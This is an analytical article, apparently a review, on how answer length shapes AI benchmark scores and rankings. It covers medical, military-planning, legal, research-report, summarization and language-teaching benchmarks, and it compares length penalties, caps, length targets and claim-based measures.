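| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
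| HealthBench Professional | 40.7 | 46.8 | 38.4 | 44.1 |

The gains on HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional are large with or without the length adjustment. On HealthBench itself, Luna's raw score is slightly lower than the other model's, and it leads only because of the bonus for answers under 2,000 characters. Both models receive the bonus, but Luna's is larger because its answers are 355 characters shorter.

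The length-adjusted score measures quality and brevity together. A patient may well prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, but someone who wants to know which model makes fewer medical omissions should also look at the raw scores.

### Models from other companies

OpenAI estimated the penalty rates from its own models. Applying them to Claude or Gemini assumes that those models also gain 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters. The penalty would take too many points from a model whose extra text was more useful than that of OpenAI's models.

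Checking whether a ranking survives a length penalty requires raw scores and answer lengths, which published comparisons often omit. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Vellum listed only length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional. Astra scored 63.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6. Without the lengths, we can't calculate the break-even rate for Astra and the Claude models. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench results on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so Astra's score needs caution.

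*InclusionMed* reports independent results for 22 models from 11 families. The collaboration ran each of the 525 HealthBench Professional cases eight times per model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and applied OpenAI's length adjustment. The paper doesn't give overall raw scores or answer lengths, but for the ten best models it reports unadjusted results by type of criterion and length-adjusted results by type of task. The unadjusted results are pass rates weighted by each criterion's points.

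| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria met, no length adjustment** | | | | |
| Medical accuracy | 77.4% | 75.6% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Completeness | 84.2% | 73.9% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Clinical actionability | 86.2% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| Medical safety | 81.1% | 81.7% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| **Score after length adjustment** | | | | |
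| Internal medicine | 63.6 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| Surgical specialties | 56.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 59.5 | 63.6 | 51.2 | 41.9 |

Before the length penalty, Opus 5.5 does better than Astra on accuracy, completeness and actionability, which together make up about three quarters of the criteria across InclusionMed's benchmarks. After the penalty, Astra leads in all six medical specialties that the paper compares. The same judge produced both sets of results, so bias toward one company's style can't easily explain the reversal. Most likely, Opus wrote longer answers and so lost more to the penalty.

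DeepSeek and Qwen show an even larger change. Qwen meets a larger share of the criteria than DeepSeek in six of the collaboration's eight types, and trails by less than 1.5 percentage points in the other two. Yet DeepSeek has the higher adjusted score in all 14 body-system groups, typically by about 9 points. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, Qwen's answers would have to be about 3,100 characters longer than DeepSeek's to produce a 9-point difference in penalty.

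The comparison is indirect because the pass rates pool criteria from all the cases, while the scores are calculated for each case and then averaged. This difference could account for part of the change. Still, the results suggest that rankings across companies may not be as stable as the ranking of OpenAI's own models on HealthBench Professional. Those models gave answers of fairly similar length, with seven of the eight between 3,228 and 3,818 characters. If length varies more between developers, the choice of penalty rate will matter more.

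### Shortening answers to raise the score

OpenAI's prompts do not tell models about the penalty, but developers know about it and can write their own prompts to account for it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco did this with MDIA, a medical system developed by their employer, TietAI. MDIA uses Google's Gemini models in seven stages. One stage gathers information with medical search tools, another sends the case to a specialist or general reasoning stage, and the last two write and check the answer.

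One version of MDIA averaged 4,383 characters per answer. For a later version, the researchers instructed the writing stage to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the checking stage to trim the text to 3,000. They told both stages to cut filler, such as introductions and headings over single sentences, but to keep drug doses, time limits, warning signs and other clinical details. The average fell to 2,789 characters.

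With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the adjusted score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The formula lets us estimate what happened before the penalty.

| MDIA version | Average characters | Adjusted score, GPT-5.4 | Penalty | Implied raw score, GPT-5.4 | Score from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shortening | 4,383 | 61.7 | 7.0 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| After shortening | 2,789 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

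Shorter answers reduced the penalty by 4.7 points, but the adjusted score rose by only 1.1, so the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the smaller penalty.

The estimate is approximate because about 80 answers in each version scored exactly zero. If the researchers' scoring raised negative results to zero, some of those answers did not receive the full penalty, and the true fall in the raw score would be nearer 3 points. The 1.1-point rise could also be due to chance, since the researchers put the sampling error for a single score at about 2.3 points.

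They nevertheless argue that shortening did not remove important content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. This is weak evidence, because an answer can lose several required points and still score above zero, and a smaller penalty can lift an answer above zero even if its content is no better.

The two versions tie at a length penalty of about 1.14 points per 500 characters, so the shorter version wins at OpenAI's rate of 1.47 but would lose at a rate of 1. Shortening the answers lost fewer points per character than OpenAI's models typically lose, but the answers still became less complete or less accurate by the benchmark's own rubrics.

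The paper is inconsistent about how the second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the shorter version. The score rises from 65.9 to 67.7 in a footnote but falls from 67.7 to 65.9 in the tables. The tables are more reliable because the researchers later discuss why Gemini's score fell.

That discussion suggests that Gemini tolerates longer answers better than GPT-5.4 does, but a simpler explanation may be that Gemini's scores exclude the length penalty. The tables don't show whether they include it. If they exclude it, we should compare them with GPT-5.4's implied raw scores, which are within a point of Gemini's in both versions. Both judges would then have found that the shorter answers met fewer criteria, and their apparent disagreement would come only from the penalty.

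Shortening MDIA's answers did not change its ranking. The longer version already led ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's best published system at the time, by 2.7 points on the adjusted score, and shortening increased the lead to 3.7. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. But two models with closer scores could easily change places if only one developer optimized for the penalty.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also object to the penalty, which lowers the score for every character above 2,000, including those in references, caveats and warnings about a particular patient's medicines. In one analysis of MDIA's answers, those under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 out of 1, against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The answers were to different questions, so the short ones may have scored lower partly because their cases were harder. The pattern still casts doubt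 on a formula that rewards every cut equally, even below 2,000 characters.

The researchers disclose that they have an interest in this argument because they developed a system that the penalty marked down. They propose leaving references and supplementary material out of the character count, testing whether the effect of length levels off, and asking clinicians to judge how quality changes with length. Clinicians could compare MDIA's long and short answers to the same questions and judge whether the missing 1,600 characters mattered.

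## Do rankings survive when the experimenter sets the answer length?

A correction for length predicts how models would have scored with answers they never wrote. An experimenter can instead tell every model how much to write and grade the answers. In the ibuprofen example, the experimenter would ask the model that wrote 80 words to write 240, then check whether it mentions blood pressure.

Setting the answer length gives stronger evidence than adjusting scores for length afterward, because it requires no estimate of how much an extra word raises the score and no assumption that every model gains at the same rate. It removes the advantage a model gets from padding its answers, without deducting points from a model whose longer answers contain more substance. But it also changes the task, because the model now has to choose what to leave out and keep to the requested length.

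### A 3,000-word limit on military planning briefs

In MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models with and without a length limit. Each of the ten scenarios supplies ten to twelve fictional documents, such as orders and intelligence summaries, totalling between 36,000 and 243,000 characters. The model writes a mission analysis, in which a military staff sets out its tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail criteria, weighted from +9 for a critical point to −9 for a critical mistake. A version of GPT-5.6 grades each analysis against these criteria.

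The prompt lists twelve sections to cover and sets a limit of 3,000 words, about the length of a real staff brief. It says that text beyond the limit will not count and advises covering every section before adding depth to any. The researchers cut longer briefs at 3,000 words before the judge sees them. Each model wrote at least three briefs per scenario with the limit and three without it.

| Model | Position with cap | Score with cap | 95% interval | Average words before the cut | Briefs over the limit |
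|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.504 to 0.646 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 0.540 | 0.458 to 0.625 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 0.514 | 0.427 to 0.600 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 0.485 | 0.411 to 0.556 | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 0.371 | 0.286 to 0.453 | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0.370 | 0.284 to 0.455 | 2,111 | 0 of 30 |
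| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 0.302 | 0.229 to 0.380 | 1,663 | 0 of 30 |

The rank correlation between a model's average answer length and its score was 0.26 with the cap and 0.70 without it. With the cap, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest answers but ranked fourteenth. Eighteen of the twenty models scored higher without the cap, and the average gain was 0.098. The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, wrote under 1,800 words even without the cap.

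Yet the two rankings correlated at 0.95, which for twenty models implies a typical move of just under two places. The most important change was at the top, where Claude Opus 5 rose from third to first as its score went from 0.514 to 0.699.

The 0.26 correlation somewhat understates the link between length and score under the cap, because it uses the length of each brief before the cut. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 5,239 words on average, but the judge saw only 3,000 of them. The length the judge saw, estimated roughly from the published word counts, correlates with score at about 0.5. A cap stops models from gaining by writing 5,000 words, but the judge still sees 3,000 words from some models and 2,000 from others.

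The better evidence against length as the explanation for the rankings comes from models with nearly equal graded lengths. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged close to 3,000 graded words, but their scores differed by 0.2. GPT-6 Astra also scored 0.11 higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash with about 670 fewer graded words.

### How length can track score without changing the order

Removing the cap made length a much better predictor of score but hardly changed the ranking. The invented example below shows how both can happen.

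| Model | Words with cap | Score with cap | Words without cap | Score without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0.55 | 7,000 | 0.70 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.45 | 6,000 | 0.57 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.40 | 4,000 | 0.47 |
| D | 3,000 | 0.30 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

The four models rank in the same order with and without the cap. Length can't explain that order under the cap, because all four write the same amount. When the cap is removed, length predicts the order perfectly because the models that were already ahead write more. Those models also gain more, so the gaps widen.

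The published correlations show that something similar happened in MA-Bench. Two rankings that agree at 0.95 must have fairly similar correlations with any third ordering. If uncapped length correlates with uncapped score at 0.70, its correlation with the capped score has to lie within these limits:

0.95 × 0.70 ± √((1 − 0.95²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.665 ± 0.223

The correlation is therefore between about 0.44 and 0.89. Models that wrote more when free to choose the length of their answers also tended to score higher when the experimenter set it. We would expect this if more capable models have more content to include. But a tendency to write a lot also helps a model use its full 3,000 words, so some of the correlation may come from that habit.

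Extra length raised nearly every score in MA-Bench, by 0.098 on average, which is more than a third of the 0.27 gap between the best and worst capped scores. It had little effect on the rankings because most models gained, and those that gained more were generally ahead already. The result could be very different on a benchmark where the weaker models wrote the most.

### Choosing what to include

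A model that can find every relevant fact can still lose points under a length cap by including the wrong ones. In one scenario, a table in the packet names seven governments that have offered help. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs cites the passage containing the table three times but refers only to "willing regional partners", so it fails the criterion that requires the names. Another of its briefs on the same scenario names all seven within the limit, so the model could find the information but didn't always include it.

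Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore say that the capped score measures prioritization as well as knowledge. The cap may have lowered Opus's score more than its rivals' scores. Opus gained 0.185 without it, while Muse Spark must have gained less than 0.125 because it ended up behind Opus. Neither ranking is a purer measure of capability, since an officer with time for 3,000 words would have reason to prefer Muse Spark, while one who wants the fullest analysis would have reason to prefer Opus.

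Whether a model kept to the limit also affected its score, though not always in the expected direction. Across all twenty models, 289 of the 660 capped briefs were too long and lost their endings. The prompt puts known facts, resources and objectives last, so a model that follows its order and writes too much loses those sections first. The four highest-ranked models went over the limit in 96 of their 120 briefs. A model that goes slightly over loses only the excess text and still uses the whole allowance, whereas Astra never used more than 2,504 of its 3,000 words.

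Astra would probably have scored only slightly higher if it had used those remaining words. Without the cap, it wrote about 4,750 more words and scored 0.078 higher, or roughly 0.016 per 1,000 words. At that rate, using the rest of its allowance would have added about 0.01, too little to move it out of fifth place. However, the first extra words may raise the score more than later ones.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

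The 95% intervals in the table extend about 0.08 either way. To calculate them, the researchers repeatedly drew ten scenarios at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated each model's average. The intervals are wide because there are only ten scenarios and a model's score depends heavily on the scenario. Neighboring models differ by 0.014 on average, so their exact order is mostly uncertain, but the data do separate the top of the ranking from the bottom.

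Two scores can differ by more than chance would explain even when their intervals overlap. Astra's intervals with the cap (0.411 to 0.556) and without it (0.487 to 0.641) overlap, but a scenario that is hard with the cap is usually hard without it. When the researchers compared the two scores scenario by scenario, the interval for the gain from removing the cap was 0.024 to 0.125, which excludes zero. Comparing two models this way could also separate some pairs whose intervals overlap, but the published intervals don't show which.

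This uncertainty also affects Opus's rise. Its capped score was 0.06 below Muse Spark's, so a different set of scenarios might have put it first under the cap as well. The correlation of 0.95 comes from two rankings that use the same scenarios, rubrics and judge. It shows that the order survives when the cap is removed on these ten scenarios, but it is weaker evidence that the order would survive on ten others.

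Refusals changed Claude Fable 5.1's rank more than the cap changed Opus's. A content filter stopped nine of Fable's 50 capped briefs, and the researchers graded whatever text remained. Fable scored 0.428 and came eleventh. Without those nine briefs, it would have scored 0.510 and come fourth.

### Do models write as much as they are asked to?

An experiment that assigns length works only if the models comply or someone enforces the limit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models with requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, for Chinese). Each request asked for an exact length, a maximum or a minimum. For exact lengths, the score falls as an answer misses its target:

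- If the answer is too short, the score is 100 × e^(−5 × the shortfall as a share of the target).
- If it is too long, the score is 100 × e^(−2 × the excess as a share of the target).

An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. No model consistently scored above 40 when the target was 4,096 words or more.

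Models did much better with maximums, and 19 of them scored above 90. That makes a cap easier to apply than an exact target, but a model can satisfy a maximum of 3,000 words by writing 1,600. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubrics, notes that its common ceiling of 2,048 tokens does not make the answers equally long either.

Part of the difficulty is that models misjudge the length of their own answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a word count at the end of each answer, models tended to underestimate the length of answers that exceeded a short limit and overestimate the length of answers that fell short of a long one. For 19 of the models, length scores were lowest on summaries, which matters for benchmarks that ask models to summarize hospital records or case files.

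Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with exact counts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. In their main analysis, 49.5% of answers from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had the right number of words. The average error was only 0.71 words, which would hardly matter in a 3,000-word brief.

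The wording of the instruction mattered more. Telling models to avoid any number of words other than the target lowered compliance to 28.9%. With another version, "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs changed order, and Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. These rankings measure compliance, not professional skill, and the answers were very short. Still, a benchmark that relies on an instruction to control length may favor models that respond well to that particular wording.

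Compliance with a length instruction can also depend on a model's capability. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), a study of aesthetic critiques, requested specific word ranges. GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B always complied, while three older open models did so less than half the time. A hard limit of 200 tokens then cut off 92% of one older model's critiques mid-sentence. Under such a limit, weaker models may lose points for unfinished answers as well as for gaps in their knowledge.

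### The same target for short and long writers

A length target can reveal more than a cap because models that write briefly are also told to write more. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried this with research reports in *DRBench Pro*. Their benchmark gives each report a score that combines how broadly and how deeply it covers facts and relationships taken from Wikipedia. Seven models researched 24 topics using the same copy of Wikipedia, first without a length target and then with a target of 1,200 words.

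| Model | Score, no target | Words, no target | Score, 1,200-word target | Words, 1,200-word target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.1 | 2,252 | 43.3 | 1,198 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.2 | 1,622 | 44.3 | 1,496 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.1 | 1,899 | 41.9 | 1,350 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.2 | 1,448 | 38.2 | 1,225 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 1,308 | 38.1 | 1,239 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 35.8 | 878 | 33.4 | 1,163 |
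| Gemma 4 31B | 32.1 | 643 | 34.0 | 1,035 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.93. The top two models swapped places with each other, as did the bottom two, and no other ranks changed. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 17.0 points to 10.9, so differences in length probably accounted for some of the original gap, though most of it remained.

GLM may have ranked first because it did not keep to the target length. Its reports were about 300 words longer than Qwen3.8's, and it scored 1.0 point higher. Qwen3.8's score had dropped by 5.8 points when its reports became 1,053 words shorter, a loss of about 0.55 points per 100 words. At that rate, another 300 words would have raised Qwen3.8's score by 1.6 points and put it back in first place.

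The bottom of the table gives better evidence on whether brief models leave out relevant points they could have made. Gemma wrote 61% more and gained 1.9 points, while Qwen3.7 wrote 32% more and lost 2.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score changed by 1.2 points although its length hardly changed, so changes of this size may be mostly noise. If the two briefest models had been leaving out many relevant points, writing longer answers should have helped them more.

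Huang and colleagues also scored what the models had found before writing their reports. Qwen3.7's findings covered slightly more of the main research directions than Qwen3.8's, but its final reports fully met only 36% of the criteria that its findings had fully met, compared with 66% for Qwen3.8. Its low score therefore came largely from what it included in its reports, and a longer target length didn't fix that.

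Huang and colleagues treat the experiment as a supplement to their main ranking. They warn that requiring answers of equal length tests compression and selection as well as coverage. MA-Bench's cap has the same problem.

### Making the weaker legal answer longer

Experimenters can also set length by reversing which of two answers is longer. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but the higher-level answers were also usually longer.

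The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the better ones, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the better answer's original advantage over chance. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the better answer would win about 56% of votes at equal length.

The estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that every other difference between the answers has the same effect as before. The second assumption is doubtful because a newly generated longer answer may also cover more law. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole effect as bias, since good legal work often has to discuss exceptions and competing interpretations. The experiment compares three instructions to one model, so it cannot show how a ranking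 of different models would change. But it suggests that experienced lawyers' preferences can depend heavily on length or the differences that come with it.

### Concise, default and detailed clinical answers

Few benchmark makers can afford to run every model at several answer lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* takes the cheaper approach described earlier. It varies the length for only two models and uses the results to correct the scores of all ten in its ranking.

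DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max each answered 406 clinical cases three times, with prompts that asked for a concise but complete interpretation, an interpretation, or a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters with the concise prompt to 1,905 with the detailed one, and Qwen's grew from about 824 to 2,519. Both models' scores rose with length. The table shows how much the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose per 1,000 characters, with 95% intervals. Standardized cases state the clinical question, while real-world cases present a laboratory report and leave the model to identify the problem.

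| Model | Standardized cases | Real-world cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

On the standardized cases, switching from the concise prompt to the detailed one raised DeepSeek's score by roughly 0.11 and Qwen's by roughly 0.07. In the main ranking of those cases, the models in second and seventh place are only 0.09 apart. Changing a few words in the prompt could therefore move a model several places if its rivals' answers stayed at their usual length.

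The researchers averaged the four slopes to get 0.058 per 1,000 characters and applied that rate to all ten models' ordinary answers. Their formula has the same form as OpenAI's length penalty, but its reference length is the median for each type of case, which is 1,151 characters for standardized cases and 1,730 for real-world ones. They adjusted each answer's score separately, never let it fall below zero, and kept any answer with a safety-critical error at zero. The rate is about 2.9 points per 500 characters on a 100-point scale, almost the same as OpenAI's penalty on HealthBench, but the similarity means little because these answers are in Chinese, which fits more information into each character than English.

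The order of the ten models stayed the same on real-world cases. On standardized cases, the rankings before and after adjusting for length correlated at 0.93. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, stayed first, but Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second to fourth and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. Doubao had led Kimi by 0.011 with answers more than twice as long. Kimi overtakes Doubao if the length adjustment exceeds about 0.009 per 1,000 characters. All four measured slopes are well above that, so this reversal does not depend on the exact estimate.

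The order on real-world cases didn't change, but this result is less secure. After the adjustment, GLM-5.3 stayed ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.0025. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass it if the adjustment used a slope of about 0.07 per 1,000 characters, and DeepSeek's slope on standardized cases was higher than that. The order changes more when the two types of case are combined. The correlation between the raw and adjusted orders is 0.89, and Doubao falls from fourth to seventh.

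The researchers call this a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the results change under a different assumption. Eight of the ten models did not write concise or detailed answers for the experiment, so their slopes are unknown, and the two measured slopes on standardized cases differ by nearly a factor of two. The adjusted scores therefore show what the ranking would be if every model gained 0.058 per 1,000 characters. The researchers do not claim that the adjustment removes the influence of length.

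## How can a summary's content be measured apart from its size?

Summaries are the hardest answers to correct for length because brevity is part of the task. A doctor who asks for a one-page summary of a 200-page record wants the model to leave most of it out, but each extra sentence can add a fact the doctor needs, so coverage rises with length. A length penalty may therefore lower a summary's score for being complete, but if the score ignores length, a text too long to be useful as a summary may rank highly.

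*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) attributes the conflict between completeness and conciseness to the limited number of words. A writer who includes one detail has to drop another, so it is difficult to maximize both.

The best length also depends on who or what is scoring. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) scored summaries of 50, 100 and 150 tokens with several measures.

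| Measure | What it assesses | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | consistency with the source text | 50 tokens |
| BERTScore | similarity in meaning to a reference summary | 50 tokens |
| ROUGE-1 | words shared with a reference summary | 100 tokens |
| Language model's rating | overall quality | 150 tokens |

BERTScore hardly changed with length, but summaries were far more consistent with the source at 50 tokens than at 100 or 150. A ranking based on a model's ratings could therefore favor the systems that write the most, even if their summaries contain more errors.

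### Counting facts and claims

One way to measure a summary's content is to count pieces of information instead of words. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the summary content unit, a short statement of a single fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Other researchers call similar units claims or key facts. People originally had to extract these units by hand, which was slow and expensive, but language models can now do it. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) uses GPT-4o mini.

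Two measures follow from these counts:

coverage = key facts in the summary ÷ all key facts in the record

precision = key facts in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

Suppose four models summarize a hospital record that has 20 key facts. The numbers below are invented, and each key fact counts as one claim. F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, or 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision).

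| Summary | Words | Claims | Key facts | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| B | 250 | 15 | 12 | 60% | 80% | 0.69 |
| C | 150 | 10 | 9 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |
| D | 400 | 22 | 11 | 55% | 50% | 0.52 |

Coverage ranks the summaries A, B, D, C. A summary scores higher the more facts it includes, regardless of how long they take to read, so a copy of the entire record would score 100%. D ranks above C because it has two more facts, even though it is 250 words longer.

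Precision has the opposite weakness, because a single sentence with one key fact would also score 100%. F1 penalizes both extremes. Liu and colleagues also use a harmonic mean to combine completeness and conciseness. A summary that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. In the example, F1 ranks D last and leaves A and B almost tied.

Precision also depends on what the judge checks the claims against. If the judge uses the list of key facts, true but minor details lower precision. If the judge uses the whole record, only false claims lower it, so a complete copy of the record would have perfect precision and coverage. Checking for false claims is essential, but it doesn't discourage unnecessary length.

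### Counting words can reverse the ranking

In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI compared word counts with claim counts for vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Fourteen models described 4,870 images that already had three human-written reference captions each.

The researchers measured precision in two ways. The first was the share of a caption's content words that also appeared in the reference captions. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each caption into claims and compared them with the reference captions. Precision was then the share of claims that the references supported, excluding claims that could not be checked against them.

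The two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02. Qwen3.5-4B came last when the researchers counted words (0.313) and first when they counted claims (0.879). Its captions were on average seven times as long as those of InternVL3.5-4B (5,229 characters versus 752) but contained only about a third more claims (18 versus 13.3). Much of the extra text described how the model was approaching the task. Those words had no match in the human captions, so the word-based measure counted them as errors.

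Claim counts are the better measure of accuracy here. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's verdicts against the images and found few mistakes. But the judge received only text, so it could mark a true detail as unsupported if all three human captions left it out.

Coverage and precision can also favor different models. Qwen3.5-2B's captions mentioned the required item in 80.3% of cases, compared with 67.2% for DatologyAI's more concise 2B model. But only 79.9% of Qwen's captions had at least 70% of their claims supported, compared with 90.1% of DatologyAI's. A single average for captioning would hide this difference.

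### German laws, court decisions and government reports

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on work for the German public sector, including summaries of EU laws, Swiss court decisions and government publications. Reference summaries averaged 818 tokens for the EU laws and 91 for one set of ministry publications, so a 300-token summary would be a little over a third of the expected length for a law and more than three times that for a ministry publication.

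The overall summarization score is the average of four measures:

- **BERTScore** matches each token in the summary to the most similar token in the reference, and the reverse.
- **SemScore** compares the meaning of the two texts as wholes.
- **Factual correctness** is an F1 score based on claims. GPT-4o Mini extracts the claims from both texts and checks each set against the other.
- **German proportion** is the share of summaries written in German.

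Dalerci and colleagues compared these scores with each model's length ratio, which is its average output length divided by the length of the reference. Longer summaries tended to have lower BERTScores (rank correlation −0.37), because unnecessary tokens had no good match in the reference. Length had almost no correlation with factual correctness.

| Model | Overall position | Position on factual correctness | Position on BERTScore |
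|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 2 | 29 |

The near-zero correlation for factual correctness could arise because extra sentences raise coverage and lower precision by similar amounts. Dalerci and colleagues give a simpler explanation, having observed that the judge removed padding before scoring by condensing wordy summaries into about as many claims as shorter ones. They therefore caution that this score measures whether a summary contains correct claims, not whether it is a good summary.

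The two measures ranked 33 models consistently and disagreed on six, whose summaries averaged more than three times the reference length. Length was therefore a problem for only a few models, but one of them was Mistral Large 3, which ranks first by just 0.010. Each of its four scores counts for a quarter of the total, so a length penalty of 0.04 on any one of them would erase that lead.

For a different task, listing a document's main topics, Dalerci and colleagues did add a length penalty. If a model writes more words than the reference, they divide one of the task's two scores by the ratio of the model's word count to the reference word count, so a list with the right number of topics but twice as many words loses half of that score. They apply another penalty for the wrong number of topics. The correlation between length ratio and the overall topic score was −0.88. With a correlation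 that strong, the ranking largely reflects whether models kept to the format, and the researchers could not tell whether the wordier models were also worse at identifying topics.

Models' wordiness varied by task. Mistral Large 2.1 wrote 21 times the expected amount when listing topics, but its answers to questions were slightly shorter than the references. A length correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

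### Dividing content by length

The simplest way to account for length is to divide the number of facts by the number of words. In the four-summary example, this gives the order C, B, A, D. The measure favors concise summaries, which are useful to someone with only a minute to read. But C leaves out 11 of the 20 facts, and a ten-word summary with one fact would rank above it. Dividing by length also assumes that a summary twice as long should have twice as many facts. If the most important facts come first and later sentences add less, every long summary will look inefficient.

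Wang, Lin and Kao's method, SCURank, ranks news summaries so that a smaller model can learn from the best ones. As a compromise, it divides a summary's content score by the square root of its length in tokens. A summary twice as long then needs a 41% higher content score to rank equally. The table applies this rule to the example, using words instead of tokens and giving every fact equal weight. Positions are in brackets.

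| Summary | Coverage | Facts ÷ √words | Facts per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (1) | 0.70 (3) | 3.50 (3) |
| B | 60% (2) | 0.76 (1) | 4.80 (2) |
| C | 45% (4) | 0.73 (2) | 6.00 (1) |
| D | 55% (3) | 0.55 (4) | 2.75 (4) |

All three columns use the same formula, facts ÷ words^*p*, apart from a constant. Coverage sets *p* to 0, the square root sets it to 0.5, and facts per word sets it to 1. A ranks first if *p* is below 0.33, B if it is between 0.33 and 0.56, and C if it is higher. The right value depends on how much detail the reader would give up to save time, so it can't be determined from the summaries alone.

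SCURank also weights facts by how many of the competing summaries contain them, assuming that different models tend to include the same important facts. This is easier than asking experts which facts matter, but it could be dangerous in medicine. If only one summary mentions a penicillin allergy, that fact will receive little weight.

Dividing errors by length can also mislead. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI trained the same 2B model on two datasets. One version's captions averaged 993 characters and 1.98 unsupported claims, while the other's averaged 2,449 characters and 2.45 unsupported claims. The shorter captions had fewer errors per caption but about twice as many per 1,000 characters.

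The paper describes the two versions as similarly accurate per character, but its own figures contradict this. Accuracy was similar per claim, with 83.3% of claims supported in the shorter captions and 81.5% in the longer ones. The shorter captions had more errors per character mainly because they made almost as many claims in less than half the space.

### Length-adjusted scores for language teaching

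*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score models' answers on 1,000 tasks in second-language teaching, such as planning lessons and giving feedback. Adjusting the scores for length, to reward quality per token, changed the positions of three of the nine models.

| Model | Original score | Position | Length-adjusted score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 1 | 84.0 | 1 |
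| GPT 5.4 | 84.1 | 2 | 80.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 3 | 83.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 4 | 81.7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2 | 5 | 80.6 | 5 |

The remaining four models kept their places, so the rank correlation is 0.95. GPT 5.4 lost more points than any other model and finished only 0.3 ahead of DeepSeek, so a slightly larger penalty could have dropped it to fifth. Opus stayed first, but its lead shrank from 1.4 points to 0.3, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.7 points on each original score.

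Edgell and colleagues also recalculated the ranking using only the 267 hardest tasks, and then only the 504 tasks whose rubrics practitioners had reviewed. Neither changed the order, so this ranking was more sensitive to length than to the choice of tasks. They conclude that GPT 5.4 placed second partly because its answers were longer, though some teachers may want the extra material.

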